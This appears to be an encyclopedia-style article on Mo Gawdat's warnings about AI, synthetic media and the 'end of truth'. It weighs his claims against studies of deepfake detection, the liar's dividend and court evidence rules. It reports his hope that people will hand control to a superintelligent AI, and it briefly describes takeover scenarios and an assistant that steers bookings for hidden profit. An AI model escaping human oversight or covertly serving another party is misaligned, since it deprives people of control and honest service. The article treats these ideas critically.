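# Mo Gawdat on AI, deepfakes and the loss of shared truth

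## Who is Mo Gawdat, and why does he fear people more than machines?

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian-born technology executive, author and podcaster who spent about twelve years at Google and now warns the public about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has told interviewers that AI will make it hard for people to tell what is real. Faked videos are a small part of that warning. He talks more about social media feeds that steer their users, and about leaders and media that lie. His warning rests on a view that he set out in his book *Scary Smart* (2021) and has hardened since. He thinks the danger of the coming years lies far more in what people will do with AI than in what AI might decide to do by itself.

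Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Synthetic media are text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. An AI-generated picture of an invented landscape is therefore synthetic media but not a deepfake. A cloned voice can be a deepfake even when listeners know it is fake. For example, when Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, interviewed Gawdat in 2023, he played a meditation in an imitation of the entrepreneur Gary Vaynerchuk's voice and told his audience that Vaynerchuk had never recorded it, according to The Singju Post's transcript of the episode, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*

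### Career and standing

Gawdat worked at IBM, NCR and Microsoft before joining Google in 2007, according to Walker Webcast's *Mo Gawdat*, the page for an interview from about 2022. He spent seven years as Google's vice president of emerging markets, where he helped people get online and opened sales offices. He then talked his way into Google X, the company's laboratory for self-driving cars, robotics and other high-risk projects. Google let employees spend a fifth of their time on other projects, and he offered his to the Google X team. He recalled in Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*, a 2023 podcast interview, that the team said they had not asked for it and he answered that the choice was not theirs. He stayed for five years as chief business officer.

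The death of his son Ali in 2014 led Gawdat to write about happiness. He published *Solve for Happy* in 2017 and then started a podcast called Slo Mo. He also still sells technology. The publisher's note on his newest book, *Alive*, credits him with co-founding more than twenty businesses. In September 2026 he told an audience in Barcelona that his latest business, Emma.love, which uses AI to bring people together, already had a valuation of $100 million before its launch (Vlachakis, 2026, *Mo Gawdat*).

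This career as a programmer and business executive gives him authority on software and how technology companies make decisions, but very little on media, persuasion or misinformation, where he was not a researcher. He has programmed since childhood and, by his own account, wrote code well into his fifties. He watched modern machine learning arrive from inside one of the companies that built it, and he knows how executives make decisions when a rival is close behind. Interviewers tend to overstate his expertise. The host of Young and Profiting introduced him as the foremost expert on AI and its effects on the world, and said he had been part of the labs that "initially created AI", although the field dates from the 1950s.

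Most of what Gawdat has said is recorded in podcast transcripts, which contain errors such as "Max Tedmar" for the physicist Max Tegmark. His overall argument is clear enough across several interviews, but the wording of any one sentence may not be exact.

### The inevitables of *Scary Smart*

Gawdat traces his alarm to a Friday at Google X. A team there had left a farm of robotic arms to try picking up children's toys without programmed instructions. For weeks they failed. Then, as he walked past, one arm picked up a soft yellow ball. On Monday every arm could do it, and a couple of weeks later, he says, they were picking up everything. The speed shook him, and so did the thought that the builders would have very little influence over such machines once they became intelligent. The arms also reminded him of his own children learning to grasp things, and he still thinks of AI as a child that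 learns its values from the people around it.

*Scary Smart* bases its argument on three things that Gawdat calls inevitable. The first is that AI will not be stopped, because companies and countries distrust one another. Everyone might be better off going slowly, but each expects the others to press on, so none dares to pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 Gawdat gave the example of an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, that called for a halt to AI development. He paraphrased Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that he could not comply because Google would go under if it stopped alone. And even if every large company did stop, there would still be a fourteen-year-old writing code in a garage.

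Gawdat also claims that AI will become far smarter than people. In the book, he follows the futurist Ray Kurzweil in forecasting that it will be a billion times smarter by 2045, a gap he likens to the one between Einstein and a fly. He argues that machine intelligence compounds, growing from one unit to two, then four, then eight, while people intuitively expect two, three, four. Machines also share what they learn, so when a person corrects one self-driving car, every other car in the fleet learns the lesson. Some of his arithmetic is looser. He told Bartlett that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155 and that a tenfold improvement would mean an IQ of about 1,600, but IQ scores rank people against one another, so multiplying one by ten doesn't give a measurable result.

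The third inevitable is that bad things will happen. Gawdat made clear in 2023 that he meant what life looks like "when you no longer need Drake", not robots sent back from the future. Someone had just cloned the rapper's voice for two popular songs. People lose work, income and standing because a machine does what they did.

By the end of the book, Gawdat has added a fourth, hopeful inevitable. He thinks less intelligent people tend to wreck their surroundings for convenience, while more intelligent people look for ways to live without destroying anything, and he extends this trend to machines. He argues that a very intelligent AI would prefer to create abundance, and would refuse a stupid order to kill a million people when it could settle the dispute with the other side's AI in a microsecond. He therefore expects the trouble to come before then, in what he calls AI's teenage years, when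 machines are already powerful but people still give the orders.

### Why he expects people to do the harm

Gawdat's argument about misuse starts from the claim that tools magnify whatever their users bring to them. In his example, a person who walks at 5 kilometres an hour can travel at 250 miles an hour or more in a car, and a computer similarly magnifies a person's ability to do arithmetic. AI, he argues, is the strongest magnifier yet. In August 2025, he said that at present it will magnify "the evil that men can do". The remark comes from The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), the transcript of a later conversation with Bartlett.

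Gawdat's complaint is about the people who control AI and the pressures on them, not about people in general. In 2023 he called humanity "divine" and pointed out that nearly everyone around the world who hears about a mass killing disapproves of it.

Gawdat's first concern is competition. He regards Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as ethical men who are trying hard to make AI safe. But the chief executive of a listed company owes a duty to its shareholders, and Gawdat thinks that duty obliges him to keep advancing AI even against his conscience. He thinks money has a similar effect, and he advises listeners to ignore what a technology leader says and ask what the speaker stands to gain. He puts the stakes for OpenAI's Sam Altman at hundreds of billions of dollars. He extends this reasoning to war, noting that the world spent $2.71 trillion on it in 2024 and concluding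 that many wars serve to use up old weapons so that armies will buy new ones. He offers little support for such a large claim, and part of that support is an estimate of what the American arsenal cost to build, which he got from his own AI assistant, Trixie.

Gawdat argues that as tools have come to do more of the work, their owners have taken larger rewards. The best hunter in a tribe had only a spear and could feed everyone for a few extra days. The best farmer had the soil, the industrialist had the factory, and the technologist had the network. Gawdat expects the owners of AI platforms to take the most of all. But cheap technology also spreads power downwards, and he cites the Houthis in Yemen, who can threaten an American warship with a $3,000 drone. He thinks people at the top will feel less secure as a result and will respond with surveillance and forced compliance.

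Gawdat's argument also covers ordinary users. In 2023 Bartlett described an influencer who had cloned herself as a chatbot and earned about $70,000 in a week from men who sent it voice messages. Gawdat would not blame her for recognizing how the times were changing. But a few minutes later he said that the biggest threat facing humanity was "humanity in the age of the machines", and immediately used the same sum as his example of how people will abuse AI.

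He therefore thinks people will use AI to do harm before AI does harm in pursuit of its own aims. This is why, in the 2023 interview, he put the chance of killer robots hunting people through the streets at "zero percent", his best-known figure. He expects whoever builds such robots to hand them to human commanders, who will order killings before the machines have any reason of their own to kill. A government might also start a nuclear war itself on hearing that an enemy had put its arsenal under AI control. When Bartlett suggested that an AI could escape from its servers and install itself in Tesla's household robots as a software update, Gawdat replied that a human hacker with a grudge against Tesla would take over the robots first.

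Gawdat did describe two ways AI could wipe out humanity without a person directing it to. An AI might decide that oxygen was rusting its circuits and remove it from the air, without considering the effect on people. Or it might want New York City for data centres and clear out the residents as pests. He rated the likelihood of these at zero as well, but added "at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years", which leaves open the possibility that they happen later. His reasoning is about the order of events, so it could show that people will do harm first, but it gives no reason to think that machines never will.

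Gawdat did not hold consistently to the zero. Earlier in the same conversation he had said that Hollywood-style machine takeovers "could happen", and that he and Bartlett might be hiding from the machines in ten years. On Young and Profiting, also in 2023, he again said that AI might threaten human existence within ten to twenty years. He ranked other dangers above it because they had already begun: the concentration of power, "the end of truth", and the loss of jobs along with the social order built on them. He has been more consistent about that ranking than about the zero, which is better read as emphasis.

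### From a warning to a forecast

In 2023 Gawdat still believed that people could change course, but in August 2025 he told Bartlett that a short-term dystopia was coming and there was "no escaping that". He expected it to last 12 to 15 years, which would be until 2037 to 2040 if counted from the interview. He predicted that signs of it would multiply in 2026 and that a clear slide would follow in 2027. When Bartlett asked why, Gawdat talked about geopolitics and the profits of lending for war, but did not explain how he had arrived at the dates. When Bartlett called it an AI dystopia, Gawdat corrected him and said it would be a "human-induced dystopia using AI".

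"Unavoidable" needs qualifying, because in the same interview Gawdat said that the outcome was completely in human hands, that anyone who claims to predict the future is arrogant, and that he was begging to be wrong. But he no longer expects people to notice in time.

Gawdat uses the acronym FACE RIPS for the seven things he says AI will redefine in the dystopia: freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power. His list has nothing for the final S. Several of these changes affect one another. He expects threatened elites to tighten their control, which reduces freedom. He also expects machines to replace workers, governments to pay the jobless a basic income, and the owners of the machines to come to resent the cost and cut the payments. He expects reality to suffer from the same causes as the other six.

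Gawdat thinks the dystopia will end when people hand control over to AI. He called that moment "our salvation" because he believes human stupidity does more harm than machine intelligence would. He expects competition to bring about the handover, even if nobody chooses it for noble reasons. Once one company lets an AI design its next AI, he argues, the others must do the same or fall behind, and engineers will soon carry out the AI's requests without examining them. He recalled that Google's staff already did this on a small scale, installing another server wherever the system requested one.

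Gawdat had voiced this hope about three years before 2025, when he said on Walker Webcast that he was very optimistic about the day people hand over to machines smarter than themselves. But his confidence is hard to reconcile with what he told Bartlett in 2023, when he called the arrival of superhuman AI a singularity, a point beyond which nobody can know which way things will go. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on the lack of any way to ensure that such a machine would have human interests in mind. The rescue Gawdat hopes for depends on the fourth inevitable, and will fail if greater intelligence does not bring greater benevolence.

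His argument kept the same structure in 2026. He returned to Bartlett's podcast in June, and the episode notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) identify "the people in charge" of AI as the main danger and say that he wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control. According to the notes, he also says that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across the board, has already arrived, and that 30 per cent of jobs will disappear by 2027. The notes announced his book *Alive*, written with Trixie as a named voice, for October. The publisher's blurb for *Alive* likewise blames "the values of those who wield" AI rather than the technology, though a blurb is weak evidence of what a book argues.

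In Barcelona that September he repeated the timetable, saying that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. He was more sober about the present, saying that AI had so far replaced mainly call-centre workers and that several companies that tried it had lost money and customers and brought people back. This is hard to reconcile with the 30 per cent. According to Vlachakis, he also claimed that autonomous weapons had been the most widespread use of AI in the previous year, and said the answer was to build as much ethical AI as possible.

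*Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (Kemelova, 2026), published on 2 December, reports on a press conference in Baku where Gawdat said that technology was advancing faster than human wisdom, ethics and empathy. He argued that AI could bring "the ultimate abundance", but that the main obstacle was institutional and cultural, because the people who run the present system have little reason to want it changed.

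## What does he say AI will do to truth?

"The end of truth" is one of the immediate dangers that Gawdat ranks above a machine takeover. On Young and Profiting in 2023, he gave it only a few sentences, just after talking about power and jobs at far greater length. He said that people see it every day, in everything from "face filters to deep fakes", and then called for a law against unlabelled AI content.

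Gawdat puts face filters beside deepfakes, although a filter smooths a person's skin in their own photograph, and often everyone knows it. Earlier in the interview, he complained that filters affect "our perception of real beauty". People who look at thousands of improved faces may come to find ordinary ones plain, even if no single picture fools them. So he meant something broader than forgery, and most of his reasoning about truth concerns what people see all day on their phones.

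He gave that reasoning when the host, Hala Taha, asked how AI could have agency and free will. Gawdat answered by describing the power that machines already have over what people know. He didn't set it out in steps, but it amounts to an argument with four premises:

- Machines choose nearly everything that people see.
- Companies build those machines to manipulate behaviour.
- A single piece of information changes a mind, whether or not the person believes it.
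- Generative AI makes false content cheap and lifelike.

If all of Gawdat's premises are right, people will find it very hard to know what is true. He overstates each of them to some degree, though he overstates the one about lifelike fakes the least.

### What recommendation engines do

A recommendation engine is software that chooses what each user of a platform sees next, usually to hold attention. Gawdat told Taha that nothing had entered her head that day that was not "dictated to you by a machine", and he named Instagram, TikTok, the news media and Google. Taken literally, this is false of anyone who had talked to another person that day, and Taha softened it to "almost nothing" in her closing summary. His examples also differ in how much the software decides, since people choose what to search for on Google and an editor may still choose a news site's top stories. A more defensible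 claim is that many people now rely on feeds and rarely learn what the recommendation engine left out.

Later in the same interview he described the engines differently. He said Instagram's developers never told the engine what to show: "You are the one that tells it." Twitter's users, he said, likewise teach its engine that rudeness is part of human behaviour. On this account nobody dictates anything, because the engine offers something and adjusts to whether the user lingers or scrolls past. The company still decides what counts as success. Gawdat needs both versions because he wants to hold the platforms responsible and also to persuade listeners that their own manners can improve AI.

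He said that social media machines have one objective, "to manipulate your behavior to their benefit", and that they are now so good at it that people seldom notice. "Manipulate" is a stronger word than his argument needs. A company that wants people to keep watching doesn't particularly need to deceive them. If its software doesn't measure accuracy, a false story will spread as well as an equally engaging true one, which is worrying even if nobody intends to mislead.

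The engines also affect the people who post. In The Singju Post's transcript of his 2023 conversation with Bartlett, Gawdat says that "we are all idiots, slaves to the Instagram recommendation engine". To spread the message of *Scary Smart* on Instagram, he said, he would have to keep adjusting his posts until the engine showed them to people. This is a better observation than the one about dictation because it describes a pressure on what people say in the first place, which will lead someone with an accurate but dull point to make a livelier one instead.

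### The brunettes and the blondes

To show how little it takes to change a mind, Gawdat told Taha he had seen a statistic that morning from a Stanford University study, which found that brunettes were on average taller than blondes. Then he admitted he had made it up, and asked whether that made any difference. The passage is easiest to follow in Young and Profiting's *Ex-Google Officer Mo Gawdat Warns About the Dangers of AI*, a re-release of the interview with a cleaner transcript.

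He said that if Taha trusted him, she would look at brunettes and blondes differently for the rest of her life. If she mistrusted him, she would spend some time checking, and the claim would still stay in the back of her mind. She might take up research to prove him wrong, or become fanatical, post about it online and spend years defending the lie or trying to expose it. Whatever she did, he told her, he had "affected your mind forever".

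Gawdat has arranged the example so that no reaction could count against him, since disbelief is an effect too. But affecting someone is much less than deceiving them. A listener who checks the claim and finds no support for it has lost half an hour and ended up with a correct belief. His reasoning also applies equally to true information, as he more or less conceded when he said he could affect her "whether true or false", so it can't explain why truth in particular should suffer. And "forever" is wrong for most of what people hear in a day, because they forget it.

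The example still shows something he didn't mention, which is that a false claim can take far less time to invent than to check. The invented finding was trivial, it carried Stanford's name, and nobody had a motive to doubt it, so most listeners wouldn't have questioned it. He made it up in a few seconds, and checking it would take far longer. Nobody can check more than a handful of the hundreds of items in a day's feed. This makes it hard to stay well informed, but the problem is much older than AI, and the fib in this example was told in conversation without any machine.

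### Fake video and cloned voices

In Gawdat's argument, generative AI makes fibbing even easier. He told Taha that by the following year anyone would easily be able to make an Instagram reel with no human in front of the camera. He reasoned that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could produce a realistic human-like picture in under a tenth of a second, and that video ran at ten frames a second. Video normally runs at 24 or more frames a second, and the hard part was making each frame match the one before. But he was right about where the technology was heading, and lifelike AI video is now an ordinary consumer product.

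Gawdat expected "patient zero" of the end of truth to appear in the US elections. He borrows the term from epidemics to mean the first clear case, when people ought to act. He told Bartlett that the world could have dealt with Covid if everyone had stayed at home for two weeks at patient zero, but that people went through ignorance, arrogance, debate and blame instead. He didn't say what the first case would look like. It could have been a forged speech, a flood of false posts or a result that half the country refused to accept, so it's hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

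In the 2023 Bartlett interview, Bartlett did most of the talking about cloned voices. He brought up songs in a cloned Drake voice, which he had played to his girlfriend and thought were as good as the real thing. He knew they were not by Drake and enjoyed them anyway. Gawdat treated the songs as a question about work. On Young and Profiting, Gawdat mentioned a Drake song himself, adding that he hadn't heard it because he didn't listen to Drake. He predicted that musicians would return to constant live performance, as when the Beatles toured, because fans would still want a human being in front of them.

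With Bartlett he was less sure. Bartlett pointed to the ABBA show in London, where holograms perform to paying crowds, and asked why anyone would need the singer. Gawdat gave the example of the car industry, where mass production left a small market for handmade cars. He suggested that in five years one or two people might buy his next book because a human had written it, and be delighted to find a typo. The joke describes a world in which people can't assume an author is human, so they look for small flaws as proof.

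The imitation of Gary Vaynerchuk came from a WhatsApp service Bartlett had built, which would send a meditation or a sleep story in the voice of almost any famous person the user named. Gawdat asked how this would disrupt people's way of life. Bartlett moved on to sex dolls and household robots, and Gawdat broke in, "Human connection is going to become so difficult to parse out." Both men were talking about companionship, where the owner may know that the companion is a machine, rather than about impostors. Bartlett then imagined a machine that no one could tell from a person and that comforted its owner, ran errands and never disagreed. Gawdat later said that some people would prefer such a machine to human connection.

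Gawdat came closer to discussing deception on Young and Profiting, when Taha asked what AI would do to human connection and he answered that it "may fool us drastically". He described an AI he was building from all his books, podcasts and talks, so that people could carry it in their pockets and ask it about happiness. He thought it would be so good within five years that nobody would need him. He was happy to make a machine version of himself, as long as people knew what they were talking to.

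Fake video ranked low among his worries in the Bartlett interview. He said that the world did not need "fake video creators", but the criminal he described had no interest in fake videos or face filters and was working out how to break into a database of credit cards. Near the end he predicted that "Truth is going to be different", but he listed this between jobs and the distribution of power and didn't elaborate. "Different" is milder than "end", and he seems to have used both words without thinking much about the distinction.

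### From fakes to lies

In 2023 Gawdat told Bartlett that mainstream outlets had a negativity bias and showed the worst of humanity, and that social media did the same. In his interviews by 2025, he was complaining mainly about powerful people who lie, and AI was a smaller part of that complaint.

In *Broken Promises*, a post from his draft of *Alive*, Gawdat (2025) compared what technology companies had promised with what they delivered. Facebook's early mission was to make the world "more open and connected", but in his view social media drove people apart and became the main cause of loneliness. Dating apps promised love but kept their users swiping. He thought the only promise kept was that capitalism would make the founders rich. He asked readers not to blame the engineers, many of whom had believed the slogans. He also made an exception for Google's leaders, writing that "don't be evil"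 still held true in their hearts. But Google owns YouTube, which recommends videos and sells advertising beside them, so this exception seems to come more from loyalty than from analysis. A failed promise is also not necessarily a lie, though he suspected that the companies had never meant to keep some of theirs.

In August 2025 he said of governments, "War is decided first, then the story is manufactured." He was speaking to Bartlett, in the later transcript from The Singju Post, and gave the freeing of Iraq as an example of such a story. He described a world in which "the top is lying all the time" and the people at the bottom were "gullible cheerleaders". He made a similar point about language in Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, an interview from when he was writing *Alive*. He said that most investment in AI went into killing, spying,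 gambling and selling, and that people called the killing "defense".

His best example of dishonesty in the August interview contains no false statement. OpenAI once argued that it should publish its code so that outsiders could find the bugs. It could later argue that publishing was dangerous because criminals might use the model. Gawdat accepted both arguments as true. "Capitalists will choose which one of the truths to say," he said, according to what suits them that day. The public would then hear only one of them, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. His usual advice to follow the money helps explain why a company picks one argument over another, but not whether the argument is sound. It would also give equally good reason to doubt Gawdat, who sells books about AI and an AI product.

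Elsewhere he stretched the word "lie" to cover almost anything he disliked. He said that unelected technologists sell their decisions to the public through the media: "All lies from A to Z." When Bartlett suggested that ambition was part of human nature, Gawdat attributed it to "media brainwashing", and he called the idea that work gives life its purpose a capitalist lie. These are disagreements about how to live, and a record can't settle them the way it can settle whether a minister said something. When Bartlett asked how he could know what was true, Gawdat answered with the golden rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, and said that everything else was unproven. That rule may be good moral advice, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a video is genuine.

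He also argued that leaders had begun to stop bothering to lie. He said they used to need a story about democracy and freedom but had discovered that they could ignore public opinion. He gave the American government's refusal to release the Epstein files as an example. If he is right, knowing the truth does people little good, and the problem is a lack of accountability. His example is weaker now, because in November 2025 Congress voted almost unanimously to make the Justice Department release the files.

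Gawdat also applied the argument to AI assistants that act on a person's behalf. He imagined asking one to book a trip and getting a British Airways ticket instead of an Emirates one because somebody earned more from the sale. He said he would never catch it. A user can at least scroll further in a feed and compare, but an assistant that returns a single booking has made the choice without showing the alternatives.

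Despite this suspicion, Gawdat trusts his own AI assistant, Trixie, a good deal. He told Digital Disruption that he had asked Trixie why Oppenheimer built the atomic bomb, and the answer was that the Germans were building one. He then told the assistant to read the history in English, German, Russian and Japanese and answer again. The new answer was that the Germans had started but stopped about three and a half months later, which he took as proof that fear had overridden reason. An early German research group did break up in 1939 after a few months, but a second replaced it within weeks and the work went on until 1945. Germany never came close to a bomb, so Gawdat was partly right, but he had accepted a misleading answer after pressing the AI to change its first one.

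### What "reality" means in FACE RIPS

Gawdat includes reality in his acronym for the things he says AI will redefine. In the August 2025 interview, he read out the list, and Bartlett said he wanted to get through all of it. They discussed freedom, economics, accountability and power, but not reality, and Gawdat did not say what he meant by it.

The obvious reading is that AI will make it harder to agree on what has happened, which would make the letter a new name for the end of truth. But the interview also contains a long passage on virtual worlds, and the word would fit that just as well. Gawdat imagined a government that found basic income too expensive and put each citizen in a room of one metre by three, with a headset and a sedative. They would sleep for 23 hours a day and live an entire lifetime each night, as Nefertiti or as a donkey. He called this creepy, then said it might be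 the most humane way to support people without work, as long as nobody had to accept it. AI would then be supplying people with a different world to live in, which is a much bigger change than misinforming them about this one. (He also puts the chance that life is already a simulation at 98 per cent, but that is a claim about what the universe is, and people inside a simulation could still agree about who won an election.)

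### Three losses that he runs together

Gawdat warns of at least three losses. People may fail to spot a fake, as when a voter believes a forged recording of a candidate. They may doubt something genuine, as when a voter dismisses a real recording because anyone could have faked it. Or they may lose their shared reality, the facts that people accept even when they disagree about what to do, as when two neighbours follow feeds that never mention the same events.

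Any one of them can happen without the others. Two neighbours might be excellent at spotting fakes and still have nothing to discuss, because one's feed shows only genuine videos of crimes by immigrants and the other's shows only genuine videos of police violence. A very good forgery might fool the whole country at once, leaving everybody with the same false belief.

Gawdat's remarks on lifelike video are about people failing to spot fakes. His account of recommendation engines is relevant to the loss of shared facts, although he describes what a feed does to one person's mind and doesn't say what happens when millions of people have different feeds. *Broken Promises* says that social media drives people apart, but he was writing about loneliness there.

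Gawdat says least about people doubting genuine evidence. This is a serious gap, because such doubt helps the powerful people he most distrusts. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the tape, and the more the public has heard about deepfakes, the more plausible that sounds. The advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. Gawdat's own message could add to it, because he teaches that people in power lie all the time and that no one can tell a fake video from a real one. Someone who believes both claims has good reason to disregard a real video.

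Government lies, which took up so much of his attention in 2025, don't fit neatly under any of the three. When a government gives a false reason for a war and most of the country believes it, people have trusted someone who didn't deserve it, but they still have plenty of facts in common and no forged video has fooled them. That was possible in 2003 without generative AI, and a perfect deepfake detector would not have prevented it.

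## Does the evidence show that people are losing track of what is real?

The evidence partly supports this. People are poor at spotting good fakes, especially cloned voices, and early signs suggest they have begun to doubt genuine recordings too. The evidence that AI has caused people to lose a shared set of facts is much weaker.

### Can people spot a fake?

In most detection studies, people see or hear a series of items, usually half of them real, and label each one real or fake, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average score of 55.5 per cent. The averages were 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text, and the margin of error on every one of these included 50. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino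 and colleagues, 2026) covered only still faces, in 36 studies with 13,197 people, and found an average of 56.1 per cent. In both analyses, people got more than four in ten wrong. Stockner and colleagues count their result as better than chance, whereas Diel and colleagues called nearly the same score chance, because the two estimates differ in statistical precision.

Accuracy depends heavily on the software that made the fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five image generators. Before any training, people judging single pictures were right 56 to 58 per cent of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Accuracy was 75 to 82 per cent with GPT-5 and almost 90 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer programs tend to give faces a polished, idealised look, which people notice. In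 *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85 per cent on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

So newer software does not always make fakes harder to spot. But these portraits came straight from the generator, without anyone removing the glossy ones as a forger would. They also showed people who don't exist, so they were not deepfakes in the strict sense, although researchers often call them that.

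Cloned voices are harder to detect than AI-generated faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 young adults on both, and they judged 65.5 per cent of faces correctly but only 54 per cent of voices. Their confidence about a voice did not predict whether they were right. The researchers also point out that participants in such tests know to expect fakes, so people may do worse in ordinary life.

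In a 2025 test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 per cent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 scam calls, some in human voices and some in AI voices, and classified six correctly on average. That is worse than chance, but the researchers' analysis suggests that listeners couldn't tell the two apart, not that they heard a difference and mislabelled it.

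Gawdat made his most concrete prediction about video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 43 per cent of the time for clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. The study used only six of those clips, and designers had picked the best ones. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers recognised 60 per cent of the generated clips overall and 41 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial video generator. Both samples are small, but both results indicate that people now take the best AI video for real more often than not.

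### How much of what people see is fake?

We can infer little about a social media feed from scores on a test in which half the items are fake unless we know how much of the feed is fake. The crisis-video reviewers also labelled 23 per cent of the real clips as AI-generated. If they watched 1,000 clips and half were fake, they would flag about 300 fakes and 115 real clips, so nearly three in four of the flagged clips would be fake. If only one clip in twenty were fake, they would flag 30 fakes and about 217 real clips, so seven in eight of the flagged clips would be real.

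Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about half of widely viewed content is fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate in October 2026. He explained it at more length in a podcast interview, Info-Tech's *AI Has Made Everything Worse*, saying that among posts with millions of views, "upwards of half is now fake", and soon adding that it was probably worse than that.

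Farid did not mention any count behind the figure. He said the question was very difficult and that even Meta and TikTok don't know what is happening on their own platforms. He also uses "fake" very broadly, to include AI influencers, people who copy other influencers, state disinformation, trolling and posts that exist only to make money. A good deal of that needs no AI. He co-founded a security company that works on deepfakes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The estimate is best treated as an experienced observer's impression of how much popular content is untrustworthy, and should not be quoted as the share of the internet that AI has made.

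Gawdat's testimony on detection carries more weight because it concerns his own work. In July 2026 he said deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had built to catch them, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

### Do people doubt what is genuine?

How much a guilty person can gain from the liar's dividend depends on how common people think fakes are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets this out as a calculation. Leaving aside files that carry a signed record of their origin, the probability that a recording is genuine once it has passed a detector is:

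(1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are fake, f is the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly rejects, and s is the share of fakes that it catches. The liar's dividend is one minus this probability. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If one recording in twenty is fake, there is about a 1 per cent chance that a politician who denies a recording that passed is telling the truth. If half are fake, the chance is about 17 per cent. Voters don't know π and judge it by what they have heard, so telling them that half of everything is fake makes a false denial more believable.

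Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a real scandal involving one of four politicians who had left office, two from each party. In three experiments everyone read about the scandal, and in the other two some people watched it on video. Some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version played on uncertainty about what is true, and another tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

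After a written report, both versions of the claim that it was fake raised support for the politician, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In one of these experiments, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Calling the report fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial.

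Politicians' false claims mostly failed to raise support when the scandal was on video. In 2021, neither the attack on opponents nor the appeal to uncertainty helped. In November 2022, the attack raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty still had no effect. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, and their effect on whether people believed the scandal was mixed. Some participants seem to have supported the politician without deciding that the story was false, which looks more like loyalty than confusion about what is real.

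All of this happened before lifelike AI video was common, and people may trust video less now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video evidence again and found that politicians who falsely called a video a deepfake were rated higher for leadership than those who apologised. The result is worrying, but an apology admits the offence, so the comparison doesn't show that lying works better than saying nothing.

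There is also some evidence that people have become more suspicious of recordings in general. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voices were real, and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that the main threat may be the loss of trust in real audio. However, the players chose to take part, and the recordings differed between the two years, so accuracy could have fallen partly because the genuine clips were harder to judge. Müller also holds a position at Resemble AI, a company that sells cloned voices.

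Results from other tests differ on whether people lean towards judging videos real or synthetic. Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study tended to answer "real". Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their own figures show that people gave that answer slightly less than half the time. Their participants did call real footage of natural scenery AI about half the time.

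Doubt can hurt honest people too. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video while AI was causing doubts about what was real, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Another video does little to convince people who already suspect that videos are fake.

### Deepfakes in court

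Courts should be among the first places to show the damage, because lawyers have a strong incentive to challenge recordings that hurt their clients. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey (1.6 per cent) had faced a challenge over deepfake evidence.

American judges are nevertheless considering a change to Federal Rule of Evidence 901, which governs how a party shows that an item is what the party says it is. OpenAI and Meta have both warned that deepfakes could cause problems for courts. An earlier draft of the change, Rule 901(c), would have required a party challenging an item as fake to show first that a jury could reasonably find it fabricated. Only then would the other side have had to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. Such a rule would stop lawyers from forcing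 the other side to prove an item genuine just by calling it a deepfake.

The case for acting early is that a claim of fakery can be useful even when it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe the claim, it can delay the trial, force an expensive dispute between experts and make the evidence count for less. The survey also can't count forgeries that nobody noticed. Still, if the liar's dividend were already common in American courts, far more than 15 of the judges surveyed should have come across it.

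### Do people still share the same facts?

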